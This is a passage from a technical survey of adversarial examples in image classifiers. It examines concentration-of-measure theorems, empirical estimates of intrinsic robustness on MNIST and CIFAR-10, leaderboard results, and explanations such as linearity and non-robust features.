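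In this argument, the altered image must be one that the generator could have produced. An attacker without that restriction can do at least as well, but Fawzi and colleagues show that a classifier can limit the advantage to a factor of two by first replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can make. They also prove that if two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the images, and no label is too common, then for at least 83% − 2δ of the images a single change of length 2L alters both classifiers' answers. This would explain why, as Szegedy and colleagues observed, adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

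The limit is a loose prediction for real networks. For a 100-input generator fitted to CIFAR-10, it implied that a quarter of the images could withstand changes of at most 10% of their length, but ordinary networks failed at changes of about 0.02%.

### Making an error or leaving the class

The theorems differ in which of the three definitions of an adversarial example they use. Gilmer et al., Mahloujifar et al. and Diochnos et al. require the classifier's label to be wrong for the changed input. Fawzi et al. require only that the label differ from the one the classifier gave the original input, and Shafahi et al. require only that it differ from the original input's true class.

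Diochnos and colleagues study simple rules on bit strings for which these notions give different measures of robustness. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" exactly when ten particular bits are all 1, and a learning algorithm has produced a rule that requires those ten and 90 others. The learned rule almost always answers "no", and it is wrong on only one random string in 1,024. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn about 50 zeros into ones. To make it wrong, the attacker only has to set the ten relevant bits to 1, which takes five flips on average, because the correct answer then becomes "yes" while the rule still answers "no". Counting changed answers therefore overstates the rule's robustness by a factor of about ten.

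Unlike theorems that start from an error rate, the theorems of Shafahi and colleagues apply even to a perfect classifier, because they start from the part of the space that gets a different label.

Their sphere theorem concerns a class c whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere, a condition that at most one label can fail. Draw an input at random from that class. With probability at least

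$$1 - V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2},$$

the classifier either mislabels it already or gives another label to some point within ε of it. In the proof, the points without label c cover at least half of the sphere, so expanding them by ε leaves out only a sliver of the area. Inputs in that sliver are the only safe ones.

The theorem includes V because the class might not be spread evenly over the sphere, and could lie mostly inside the sliver. V is the highest density of the class anywhere, as a multiple of the density of an even spread, so a region with a share a of the area holds at most V × a of the class. If a class fills a thousandth of the sphere evenly, V is 1,000. In 500 dimensions with ε = 0.2, at least 97% of such a class is still within ε of a point with another label.

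### How spread out a class must be

Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, and for the cube Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound. Under the same condition on the label, the probability that an input from the class is mislabelled or within Euclidean distance ε of another label is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

U is again the highest density of the class, which is 1 divided by the region's volume if the class fills a region evenly. (The original theorem has $-2\pi\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify as a misprint. They take the form above from the proof.) The number of dimensions, n, doesn't appear in the formula. The cube's diagonal grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so a fixed ε becomes a smaller fraction of it as n increases. This helps the attacker only if U doesn't grow as well.

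In practice U can grow enormously. Take CIFAR-10's format, with n = 3,072, and suppose a class evenly fills a smaller cube with sides of 0.9. This is hardly a restriction by everyday standards, since each value still ranges over 90% of the scale. But the volume is $0.9^{3072}$, so U is about $e^{324}$. The exponential has to overcome this factor before the bound rises above zero, which happens only when ε exceeds about 10. (With the misprinted exponent it would be about 7.)

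| What the class fills evenly | Bound rises above 0% at | Bound reaches 99% at | Average change per value at the first distance, in steps of 255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a tenth of the cube | 0.57 | 1.24 | 3 |
| a cube of side 0.99 | 2.98 | 3.21 | 14 |
| a cube of side 0.9 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 46 |
| a cube of side 0.5 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 120 |

Researchers commonly limit Euclidean attacks on images of this size to a distance of about 0.5. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give typical mean squared changes of $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, which are distances of 0.06 to 0.55 for 3,072 values. The bound is above zero at a distance of 0.5 only if U is below 6.9, so a class would have to fill at least 14.5% of the cube. Ten classes that don't overlap can't all do that. If a class filled a smaller cube, the sides of that cube would have to be at least 0.9994 long.

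Classes with sides of 0.9 need not be vulnerable, so even a less wasteful proof could not show that they all are. Suppose one class fills the cube in which every value lies between 0 and 0.9, and the other fills the cube in which every value lies between 0.1 and 1. A classifier can separate them by average brightness, with the threshold at 0.5. Individual values overlap heavily, but the average over 3,072 of them varies so little that this classifier almost never errs. An image lies about 2.77 from the boundary, give or take 0.26. A change of length 2, four times the length of the usual attack, can alter the answer for only about 0.15% of the images.

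Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker result. If the class occupies a volume of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$, then at least one of its images has another label within ε. For the cube of side 0.9, this again requires a distance of about 10, so requiring only one vulnerable image barely reduces the distance needed.

### Small changes to every value, large changes to a few

Many studies limit the largest change to any single value instead of the Euclidean distance. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 steps out of 255. The cube theorem is very weak for this kind of limit. For example, the images in which one chosen value is above its midpoint fill half of the cube. Letting every value change by up to 8 steps expands that half to only 53% of the cube, because changes to the other 3,071 values don't bring an image any closer to it. Shafahi and colleagues note that sets like this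 nearly attain their bound, so no better proof could remove the weakness in general.

A tighter version of the bound accounts for how small the labelled region is. If a classifier assigns some label to only a thousandth of the cube and the class fills that region evenly, at least 23% of the class's images can be pushed out of the region within the 8 steps. That could matter for a task with 1,000 categories, but again only if the class is spread out.

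Dohmatob's much stronger result for largest-change attacks, in which the necessary change shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, can't be right as stated. Suppose the data are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the classifier errs only when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33σ, which happens 1% of the time. An attacker must be able to change that coordinate by 2.33σ to cause errors on half of the inputs, however many other coordinates there are. This counterexample doesn't affect the Euclidean theorem.

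Shafahi and colleagues have a separate theorem for attackers who may change only a few values, but by as much as they like. The probability that changing k values is enough to fool the classifier is at least $1 - 2U e^{-k^2/n}$. If a class fills a tenth of the cube evenly, changing 153 of the 3,072 values is enough for 99% of its images. For the cube of side 0.9, the bound guarantees nothing until the attacker may change about 1,000 values, a third of the image.

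### Choosing the wrong label

A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, such as "ostrich", instead of any wrong label. Because of concentration, this requires only a modestly larger change to the input, even though the region with that label may be a small part of the space. The argument works for any set that isn't negligible, so the region with the chosen label can take the place of the error set. Mahloujifar and colleagues included a version of this in an appendix in 2018. If a label's region has probability greater than $\alpha(b_1)$, and $\alpha(b_2)$ is at most γ, then all but a share γ of the inputs lie within $b_1 + b_2$ of that region.

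Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues developed the targeted case in 2026 and compared its cost with that of an ordinary attack. In an ordinary attack the region to reach, everything without the original label, usually covers at least half of the space. In a targeted one, the attacker must first cover the distance at which the small region expands to half. In the cube, the isoperimetric inequality of Shafahi and colleagues puts this distance at no more than 0.51 for a region with a tenth of the volume and 1.23 for one with a thousandth, whatever the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure the cost as a mean squared change, which divides the squared distance by n, so the extra cost vanishes as n grows. A region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n would not have this advantage, and the conclusion also depends on spread-out data, an assumption they themselves consider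 doubtful for images. (In their experiments on real images, the gap between targeted and ordinary attacks was nevertheless small and narrowed at higher resolutions.)

### Ways out

Shafahi and colleagues first consider classes dense enough to escape the theorem. In the extreme case, a class is confined to a thin sheet or curve inside the cube. Such a set has no volume, so U is infinite. They suggest adding a little random noise to every value, which thickens the sheet and makes U finite. The theorem then applies, but noise of up to 8 steps in either direction guarantees only that U is below about $e^{8500}$. If U were that large, the bound would guarantee nothing at distances up to 52, and the cube's diagonal is 55.

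The classifier could also answer "I don't know". It could then label only images in small regions around the data and refuse everything else, including most of the static that fills the cube. An attacker could no longer count on reaching a wrong label, but could still make the classifier less useful by pushing images into the region it refuses. Compressing images to fewer numbers before classifying them may also help if it loses little accuracy.

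The theorems also prove only that a nearby error exists, and finding it could be computationally hard. For product distributions, in which the coordinates are independent, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find one in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of n. These attacks succeed against any classifier whose error rate isn't negligible. The values in a photograph are far from independent, so this doesn't settle how hard the search is for real images, but existing attacks on undefended networks usually find errors easily.

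### Putting a person in the classifier's place

The theorems about leaving a class don't require the classifier to make errors, so they also apply to people. If a person sorts pictures into ten categories, the bound for the cube holds for that person's labels. This makes it possible to test the theorems' conditions without knowing anything about the distribution of photographs.

Suppose each of the ten categories evenly filled a tenth of the cube. According to the table, a change of length 1.24 would then be enough to alter what a person sees in at least 99% of the pictures. A change of that length could shift two of the 1,024 pixels by half the brightness range, or every value by about 6 steps. People would still call a frog a frog after such a change, so the categories can't be spread out this way and the condition fails. In the cube of side 0.9, the necessary distance is 10, which is enough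 to repaint about 135 pixels, or 13% of the picture. That might well change a person's label, but the picture may then really show something else, so the distance is too large to count as an adversarial example.

This test also applies to the theorems that start from an error rate, even though they don't require different classes to be close together. On the two concentric spheres, the classes are safely apart, yet any classifier with a fixed error rate is vulnerable because the points are concentrated within each sphere. Photographs of dogs might likewise be concentrated among themselves and far from photographs of cats. But concentration applies to every set that isn't negligible, so the test can use any distinction that people notice within a class. To prove that a classifier with a 1% error rate on dogs has errors within 0.5 of nearly all photographs of dogs, α(0.25) would have to be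 below 1% for those photographs. Nearly every photograph of a dog facing left would then also lie within 0.5 of one of a dog facing right, and nobody could reliably tell which way dogs in photographs face.

Fawzi and colleagues argue that if images came from a smooth generator with very many inputs, as in their model, small changes would fool people on any task defined on those images. So if human vision is robust, such generators can't describe natural images. Human vision may not be entirely robust, since Diochnos and colleagues mention work on altered images meant to fool people who have little time to look. But people with time to look can tell left from right after changes of a size that makes networks confuse frogs with trucks, and a theorem that applies equally to people and networks can't explain that difference.

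## Whether real images meet the conditions of the theorems

The example of the left-facing and right-facing dogs suggests that photographs aren't concentrated in the way the theorems require. Several groups have also tested this by measurement. We only have samples from the distribution that photographs come from, but the theorems make a claim about every error set of a given size, so finding one set that grows slowly when expanded is enough to show that the claim fails for a collection of images.

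### An error set far from most digits

Gilmer and colleagues looked for such a set in MNIST. It had to contain about 1% of new digits as well as 1% of the existing ones. Labelling 1% of the test images as errors would not have worked, because a new digit has almost no chance of matching any of them exactly. Instead they used a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and placed it so that it contained 1% of the training images. They then used the test images to estimate its measure and the mean distance from a digit to it.

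The direction a flat boundary faces doesn't matter on the sphere, but it does for MNIST digits, which vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in many others. Gilmer and colleagues put the boundary across a direction of large variation and got a set with measure 0.01 and a mean distance from the digits of 6.59. A change of that length could turn 43 of the 784 pixels from black to white. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.007 and a mean distance of 1.3, which is enough to turn fewer than two pixels from black to white. The network's errors were therefore about five times closer to the digits than the artificial set was, even though its error rate was lower.

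When they put the boundary across a direction of little variation, they got a set with measure 0.0001 and a mean distance of 0.084. This set is a hundred times smaller than the first, and its mean distance is almost eighty times shorter. For MNIST, then, an error rate alone is a very poor guide to how far away the errors are, even if the boundary is flat.

### More pixels

Networks for large photographs are easier to fool than networks for MNIST digits. Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged digits to test whether the number of dimensions is the reason. They replaced each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, so b = 2 turns a 28 by 28 image with 784 pixels into a 56 by 56 image with 3,136.

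They prove that enlarging the images does not change the best robustness a classifier could have. If every classifier for the original digits has adversarial examples within ε for some share of the images, then every classifier for the enlarged digits has them within bε for at least the same share, and the reverse also holds. The factor b appears only because enlarging an image multiplies its Euclidean norm by b.

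This is because a classifier for one size can always be used on the other. We can classify a small digit by enlarging it and applying a large-digit classifier. Enlarging turns a change of length ε into one of length bε. We can classify a large digit by averaging the pixels in each block and applying a small-digit classifier. Averaging divides the length of any change by at least b, so an attacker gains nothing from changing the pixels in a block separately.

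Ordinary training still produced networks that were much easier to fool on the larger digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the training process. They then used adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. The distance at which these networks failed doubled when the digits went from 28 to 56 pixels across, and doubled again from 56 to 112, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the limit. The doubling doesn't show this, because a mediocre classifier for small digits would produce the same pattern if it first shrank the larger images by averaging blocks of pixels.

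Their other comparison keeps the number of dimensions nearly fixed. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers per image and MNIST at double size has 3,136, and both have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to how spread out the classes are. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged digit are usually the same, so the digits occupy a small part of the cube. Photographs are more varied, which should lower the maximum density U and bring the guaranteed adversarial examples closer. They did not measure U for either collection. They say only that a shift in the limit explains the difference at least in part.

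Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank high-resolution photographs, which keeps the content the same but gives the larger versions real detail. They trained 192 networks on three collections, using four designs, four resolutions, and either ordinary training or one of three kinds of defence. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for pictures that the network had to attribute to one of ten AI image generators.

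The averaging argument applies here too. A classifier for 256 × 256 photographs could average blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and pass the result to a robust 64 × 64 network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier would be about as hard to fool as the small network. It would probably lose some accuracy, since the low-resolution networks were typically less accurate. But a classifier for high-resolution photographs doesn't have to be more vulnerable.

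### Searching for the region that grows least

Gilmer and colleagues built a single artificial set for one collection of digits. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. For a given error rate α and distance ε, they look for the region that contains at least a share α of the images and whose expansion by ε contains as few images as possible. The share of images in the smallest such expansion is the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier with an error rate of at least α could have. The intrinsic robustness is 1 minus this risk.

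The distribution of images is unknown, so they count images in a sample instead. No computer can check every possible region, so they search only simple ones. Simplicity also guards against overfitting, because a very flexible region can bend around the particular images in the sample, and expanding it then takes in a much larger share of new images than of sampled ones. They found a large gap of this kind when they tried regions defined by a neural network.

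If the attacker can change each value by at most ε, each region is everything outside a fixed number of boxes. Expanding such a region by ε moves each box face inward by ε, which is easy to compute. The boxes should therefore hold dense groups of images, with few near the faces.

The search ranks the training images by the distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, which is short where images are dense. It takes a share q of the images, starting with those in the densest areas, clusters them with a standard algorithm, and covers each cluster with a box. Everything outside the boxes is the candidate error region. The search tries different values of q and, among the regions that contain at least a share α of the images, keeps the one with the smallest expansion. The researchers chose the number of boxes by how the regions performed on test images, and repeated the search ten times because the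 clustering starts at random.

They prove that the best region of this type approaches the best region of any type if the numbers of boxes and images grow together, with at least $T^4$ images for T boxes. They have no guarantee that the clustering finds the best boxes. The method also still overfitted. On CIFAR-10, with 40 boxes, changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 and α = 5%, the expanded region held 13.7% of the training images but 18.1% of the test images.

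For comparison, they used the adversarially trained networks that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images and 53.0% of images under attack at 8 steps. The search found a region containing 14.2% of the images, which grew to only 29.2%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the network misclassified 1.2% of unaltered images and 10.7% of images under attack, and the region grew from 1.35% to 8.3%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the MNIST network was close to the intrinsic limit but that concentration could not explain the gap on CIFAR-10.

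For Euclidean attacks, the same group searched unions of balls, placing each ball at the training image where it would expand least. On MNIST at a distance of 1.5, they found a region that grew from 1.08% to 2.12%. The best robust network they compared it with had an adversarial risk of 20%. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.49, close to the limit that researchers commonly use, a region grew from 5.14% to 5.83%. This makes it hard to explain the vulnerability of CIFAR-10 networks to small Euclidean attacks by the images themselves, as Shafahi and colleagues had partly done.

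### What follows from finding a region

Apart from sampling error, a region with at least 12.7% of the images expands to only 29.2%, so no theorem that relies only on concentration can prove that every classifier with this error rate has an adversarial risk above 29.2%. A better search might lower this limit by finding a region that expands even less, but failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

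The existence of the region doesn't show that any training method could produce a classifier with a 29.2% adversarial risk. The region's classifier is wrong everywhere inside it and right everywhere else. The only obvious way to build one is to take a perfect classifier and make its answers wrong inside the region, but a learning algorithm has only labelled examples to start from. The gap between 29% and 53% means that something besides concentration made the network vulnerable, but it doesn't show whether training could close the gap.

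### Half-spaces grow much more slowly

The half-spaces used by Gilmer and colleagues work better than boxes for estimating concentration. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) start from the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian data, in which a half-space is the region that grows least. They extend it to Gaussian data that varies more in some directions than others, and to other distances, including the largest change to any single value.

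A half-space contains all images for which a weighted sum of the pixel values passes a threshold. If each value can change by at most ε, the sum can change by at most ε times the total of the absolute weights, so the distance from any image to the half-space is easy to calculate exactly. A half-space expands little if its weighted sum varies a lot between images compared with that total. The algorithm takes the main directions of variation in the data, raises the weights of each one to various powers, and keeps the half-space that expands least.

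Prescott and colleagues first tested both methods on artificial data for which the correct answer is known. The data had 30,000 points, each with 784 independent Gaussian values, and the attacker could change each value by up to one standard deviation. Among regions with 5% of the probability, the one that grows least should grow to 25.95%. Their algorithm found a region that grew to 26.4%, while the older method found one that grew to 89.8%. For regions with half of the probability, the correct figure is 84.13%. Their algorithm found one that grew to 84.18%, but every region that the older method found grew to 100%.

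On real images the half-spaces also grew far less than the boxes. (Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.)

| Images | Largest change per value | Required error rate | After expansion, boxes | After expansion, half-spaces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
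| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

An expanded region can't be smaller than the original, so at 8 steps the true minimum for CIFAR-10 lies between 5% and about 6.3%. A better search could therefore lower the estimate by at most about 1.3 percentage points. On MNIST, the network's adversarial risk of 10.7% is about six times the figure for the half-space, so the earlier near match no longer holds.

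Brightness illustrates why photographs behave differently from the idealised spaces. Suppose a classifier errs on exactly the brightest 5% of images. For coloured static with 3,072 independent values, average brightness has a standard deviation of only 1.3 steps out of 255. An attacker who raises every value by 8 steps shifts the average by six standard deviations, which is enough to push nearly every image over the threshold. Photographs vary in brightness by much more than 8 steps because their pixels tend to be light or dark together, so the same attack works only on those just below the threshold.

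Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these collections. This is stronger than the 2019 conclusion that concentration was not the sole cause. The numbers support the stronger conclusion for attacks that change every value slightly.

### Images that people disagree about

These measurements ignore the labels. Shuffling the labels of all CIFAR-10 images would make robust classification hopeless, but the region that grows least would stay the same. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, use this to argue that the standard limit is too optimistic.

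They illustrate the problem with two overlapping Gaussian classes. The region that grows least is a half-space at the end of one class farthest from the other. A classifier that matched the standard limit would have to get the easiest inputs wrong and all the difficult ones right, which is roughly the opposite of what trained classifiers do.

Zhang and Evans measured difficulty using CIFAR-10H, a collection of many people's labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's label uncertainty is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. If the official label is "cat" and 60% of people choose "cat" while 40% choose "dog", the score is 0.8. A score of 0 means everyone chose the official label, and a score of 2 means everyone chose the same other label. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. The images that robust networks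 got wrong averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with below 0.1 for all images.

They then repeated the search but accepted only regions with an average score of at least 0.17. This lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82% for classifiers with an error rate of at least 8%, attacked at 8 steps. The best trained network at the time reached 66%.

The 82% figure is less certain than the 90%. The new search used unions of cubes, which are similar to the boxes that had done clearly worse than half-spaces, so a better search might raise it. The threshold of 0.17 also comes from the errors of existing networks, so the limit applies only to classifiers whose errors are about as ambiguous. Even so, the limit is 16 percentage points above the best network of 2021, so ambiguous images can't be the whole explanation either.

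Zhang and Evans also had one robust network abstain on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty. Its robust accuracy was 60.4% on the remaining images, compared with 59.5% on all of them. The largest possible gain was 1.2 points, so most of the excluded images must have been ones on which the attack already succeeded. There were too few of them for abstaining to raise accuracy much.

### Two opposite meanings of "concentration"

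Some papers say that concentrated data makes adversarial examples unavoidable, and others say that it makes them avoidable, but they use "concentrated" in different senses. In the theorems, concentration refers to expansion, which means that nearly all of the data lies close to any set with non-negligible probability. In Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, concentrated data has nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the input volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such data "localized" to avoid the confusion.

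Pal and colleagues prove that robustness requires localized data. An image is safe from changes of length ε only if everything within ε of it has the correct label. The safe images therefore lie at least ε inside the boundary of their label's region. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its boundary. If the images fit inside a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the part of the region at least ε from the boundary has at most $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ of the region's volume. For 3,072 dimensions and a change of 0.01, that is less than one part in $10^{13}$. If a classifier withstands such changes on a given share of its inputs, at least one class must have at least that share of its probability in a set this small.

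Localized data isn't enough for a robust classifier to exist, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues show that one does exist if nearly all of each class is also more than 2ε from the sets that hold the other classes. The classifier can then give each label to every point within ε of its set without conflicts.

They give an example on the sphere, where one class lies in a cap of radius 0.1 and the other covers the rest evenly. They crowd the first class towards the centre of the cap, so that its points' distances from the centre are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Its density has no upper limit, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. A flat boundary at the edge of the cap separates the classes perfectly, and a change of 0.01 can push only about a tenth of the first class across it. In high dimensions, hardly any of the second class is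 close enough to cross the other way.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localized real image classes are. For each class, they gathered at least 30,000 images and fitted a box around them, aligned with the main directions of variation. Most of the images were flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of a few hundred to a few thousand originals. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the box of an average class filled about one part in $10^{1067}$ of the cube. At 96 × 96 pixels, it filled about one part in $10^{34,900}$. The second figure is less reliable because there were barely more images than the 27,648 dimensions, which probably makes the narrowest sides of the box too short.

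With the figure for 32 × 32 pixels, the cube theorem guarantees adversarial examples only for changes with a Euclidean length of about 28, half the diagonal of the cube. The theorem is true for these images but useless, because a change of that length is enough to turn any photograph into a plain grey square.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues infer more generally that localized classes violate the assumptions of the theorems based on concentration. This is right for theorems that depend on how densely a class fills the cube, but not for theorems that start from an error rate. The two concentric spheres have no volume, so the data on them is as localized as data can be, yet it is also strongly concentrated. A perfect classifier can be robust on this data, but one with a 1% error rate can't be. A classifier with that error rate can be robust on photographs only because they also vary so much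 in a few directions, and the half-spaces rely on this variation.

### The best classifiers so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests CIFAR-10 networks at 8 steps with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and also records any stronger attack that succeeds. It lists the 2018 network of Madry and colleagues at 44.0% robust accuracy, three points below the original estimate. In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, four networks exceeded 71%. The best, published in 2024, had 73.7% robust accuracy and classified 93.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its developers had added 300 million synthetic images to the training data.

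This network's adversarial risk is 26.3%, slightly below the 29.2% from 2019. The two figures are consistent, because 29.2% was the most risk that concentration could make unavoidable for a classifier with about twice as many errors, not the lowest risk such a classifier could achieve. A fairer comparison uses the 90% limit that Zhang and Evans quote for classifiers with an error rate of at least 8%. Concentration can make an adversarial risk of at most 10% unavoidable for those classifiers, and no more than that for one with an error rate of 6.3%. At least 16 of this network's 26 percentage points must therefore have some other cause.

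The gap to the stricter estimate of 82% has shrunk from 16 points in 2021 to about 8. Much of the apparent barrier was therefore a shortcoming of training methods and data. Further training may not close the rest of the gap, since none of the limits comes with a method for reaching it. The leaderboard can also overstate a network's robustness when its attacks miss adversarial examples. One network scored 71.3% against AutoAttack but only 64.2% against adversarial examples made for a related network.

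The leaderboard also includes a network with ordinary training, which is right on 94.8% of unaltered images and 0.0% of images under attack. Its error rate on unaltered images is about one point lower than that of the most robust network, which classifies the same photographs. On the concentric spheres, networks with the same error rate had their nearest errors at about the same distance, whatever their design, but on CIFAR-10 two networks with almost the same error rate can differ by more than 70 points in robust accuracy.

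## What training adds to the geometry

The most robust CIFAR-10 network and an ordinary one have similar error rates on the same photographs, so the large gap in their robust accuracy must come from the functions they learned. Several explanations of adversarial examples therefore concern the classifiers that training produces rather than every possible classifier, and most of these explanations don't depend on volume.

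### Small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the n input values. If the weights have an average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, changes the score by εmn. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel. For a CIFAR-10 image and weights of equal size, matching the signs typically changes the score about 55 times as much as choosing them at random.

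Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers prefer components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with an attack that takes a single step, as if the network were linear around the image. When the attack changed each pixel value by 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

The sum εmn can't fully explain adversarial examples, because the difference in score between two classes can also grow with n. The earlier classifier that sorted images by average brightness is linear, yet an attacker has to change every value by about 13 steps out of 255 to bring a typical image to its threshold. A linear classifier is fragile only if it relies on patterns that differ very little between the classes. Linearity explains how tiny changes accumulate, but not why training produces classifiers that rely on such patterns.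 The linearity argument also isn't a volume argument, since it concerns the direction in which one function is steepest. On the sphere, a flat boundary is the best one a classifier could have.

An experiment in the same paper shows that the region for a class can be too small for 1,000 random draws to hit and still be one step away from random images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network 1,000 images of random noise. It assigned 93.4% of them to some class with a probability above one half. It classified about half of those as frogs and none as trucks or airplanes. They then moved noise images one step in the direction that most increased the probability of a chosen class. One step produced a "truck" from every noise image they tried, and an "airplane" about a quarter of the time.

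Later measurements rule out a strict version of the linear account, in which an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece of the network's function. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two images lie on different ones. The function even bends more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. But a function with many small bends can still be nearly straight overall.

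### Directions the data never uses

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) starts from the observation that real data seems to lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The points within ε of that surface form a tube with as many dimensions as the input space. A classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and still be wrong in much of the tube. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiments with concentric spheres, the errors lay on the data surface itself. Only one direction leads off each sphere, whereas thousands may lead off the surface that photographs lie on.

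A classifier may have many directions in which it could go wrong, but something else has to cause the errors. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that copying the label of the nearest training point is robust if the training points densely cover the surface the data lie on. Training on altered points around each example needs far more data to give the same guarantee.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, may contribute to adversarial examples by leaving part of a network's weights untrained. It changes the weights of a first-layer unit only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If all of those inputs lie in a flat subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random starting values. That part doesn't affect the unit's output for inputs in the subspace, but it can when an attacker moves an input off the subspace. Suppose the data fills 20 of 3,072 dimensions and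 the weights start at a typical size of $1/\sqrt{3072}$. The untrained part then has a length of about 1, so moving an input a distance s along it changes the unit's weighted sum by about s. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that trained two-layer networks are vulnerable in this setting. However, photographs fit a flat subspace only roughly, and many training methods steadily shrink all weights, which would shrink the untrained part toward zero.

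### Patterns that predict well and break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data that networks have learned. The paper defines a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small change to the image can reverse that correlation. Training rewards accuracy, so a network will use a faint but predictive pattern as readily as it uses an animal's ears or tail.

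To test this, they picked a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 training image. They altered the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, then gave it that label. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat", with nothing visible to justify it. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

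In a harsher version, the new class was always the next one on the list, so all pictures of one kind of object had the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would get the test photographs wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right. On photographs of nine groups of animals, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the harsher one. The networks could have learned the correct labels only from the tiny alterations, so those alterations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the same class.

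Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They built training images that kept only what an adversarially trained network responds to, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network withstood attacks of length 0.25 on 48.2% of the test images, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original photographs. Both networks were trained the same way, so the difference came from the data.

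A small example shows why training produces a classifier that relies on a fragile pattern. Suppose one pattern averages 1 in pictures of cats and −1 in pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A second pattern averages 0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first pattern alone gives the right answer 84% of the time, and the second almost never fails. If the patterns vary independently along bell curves, the most accurate linear classifier gives the second one 500 times as much weight, and a change of about 0.05 in that pattern is enough to change the classifier's answer. Likewise, in the artificial error sets for MNIST, a boundary across a direction of little variation was very close to the digits. This explanation depends on what the data contains and what training rewards, not on any measurement of volume.

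### Why the same image fools several networks

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning they also fool networks the attacker didn't target. Concentration of measure explains this poorly, because it doesn't require different networks to make errors in the same place. If two networks had flat boundaries facing in random directions in 3,072 dimensions, an attack of length 0.5 on one would typically move the image less than 0.01 towards the boundary of the other. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for images from a smooth generator, some change fools both networks, but there is no reason to expect an attacker who can see only one of them to find it.

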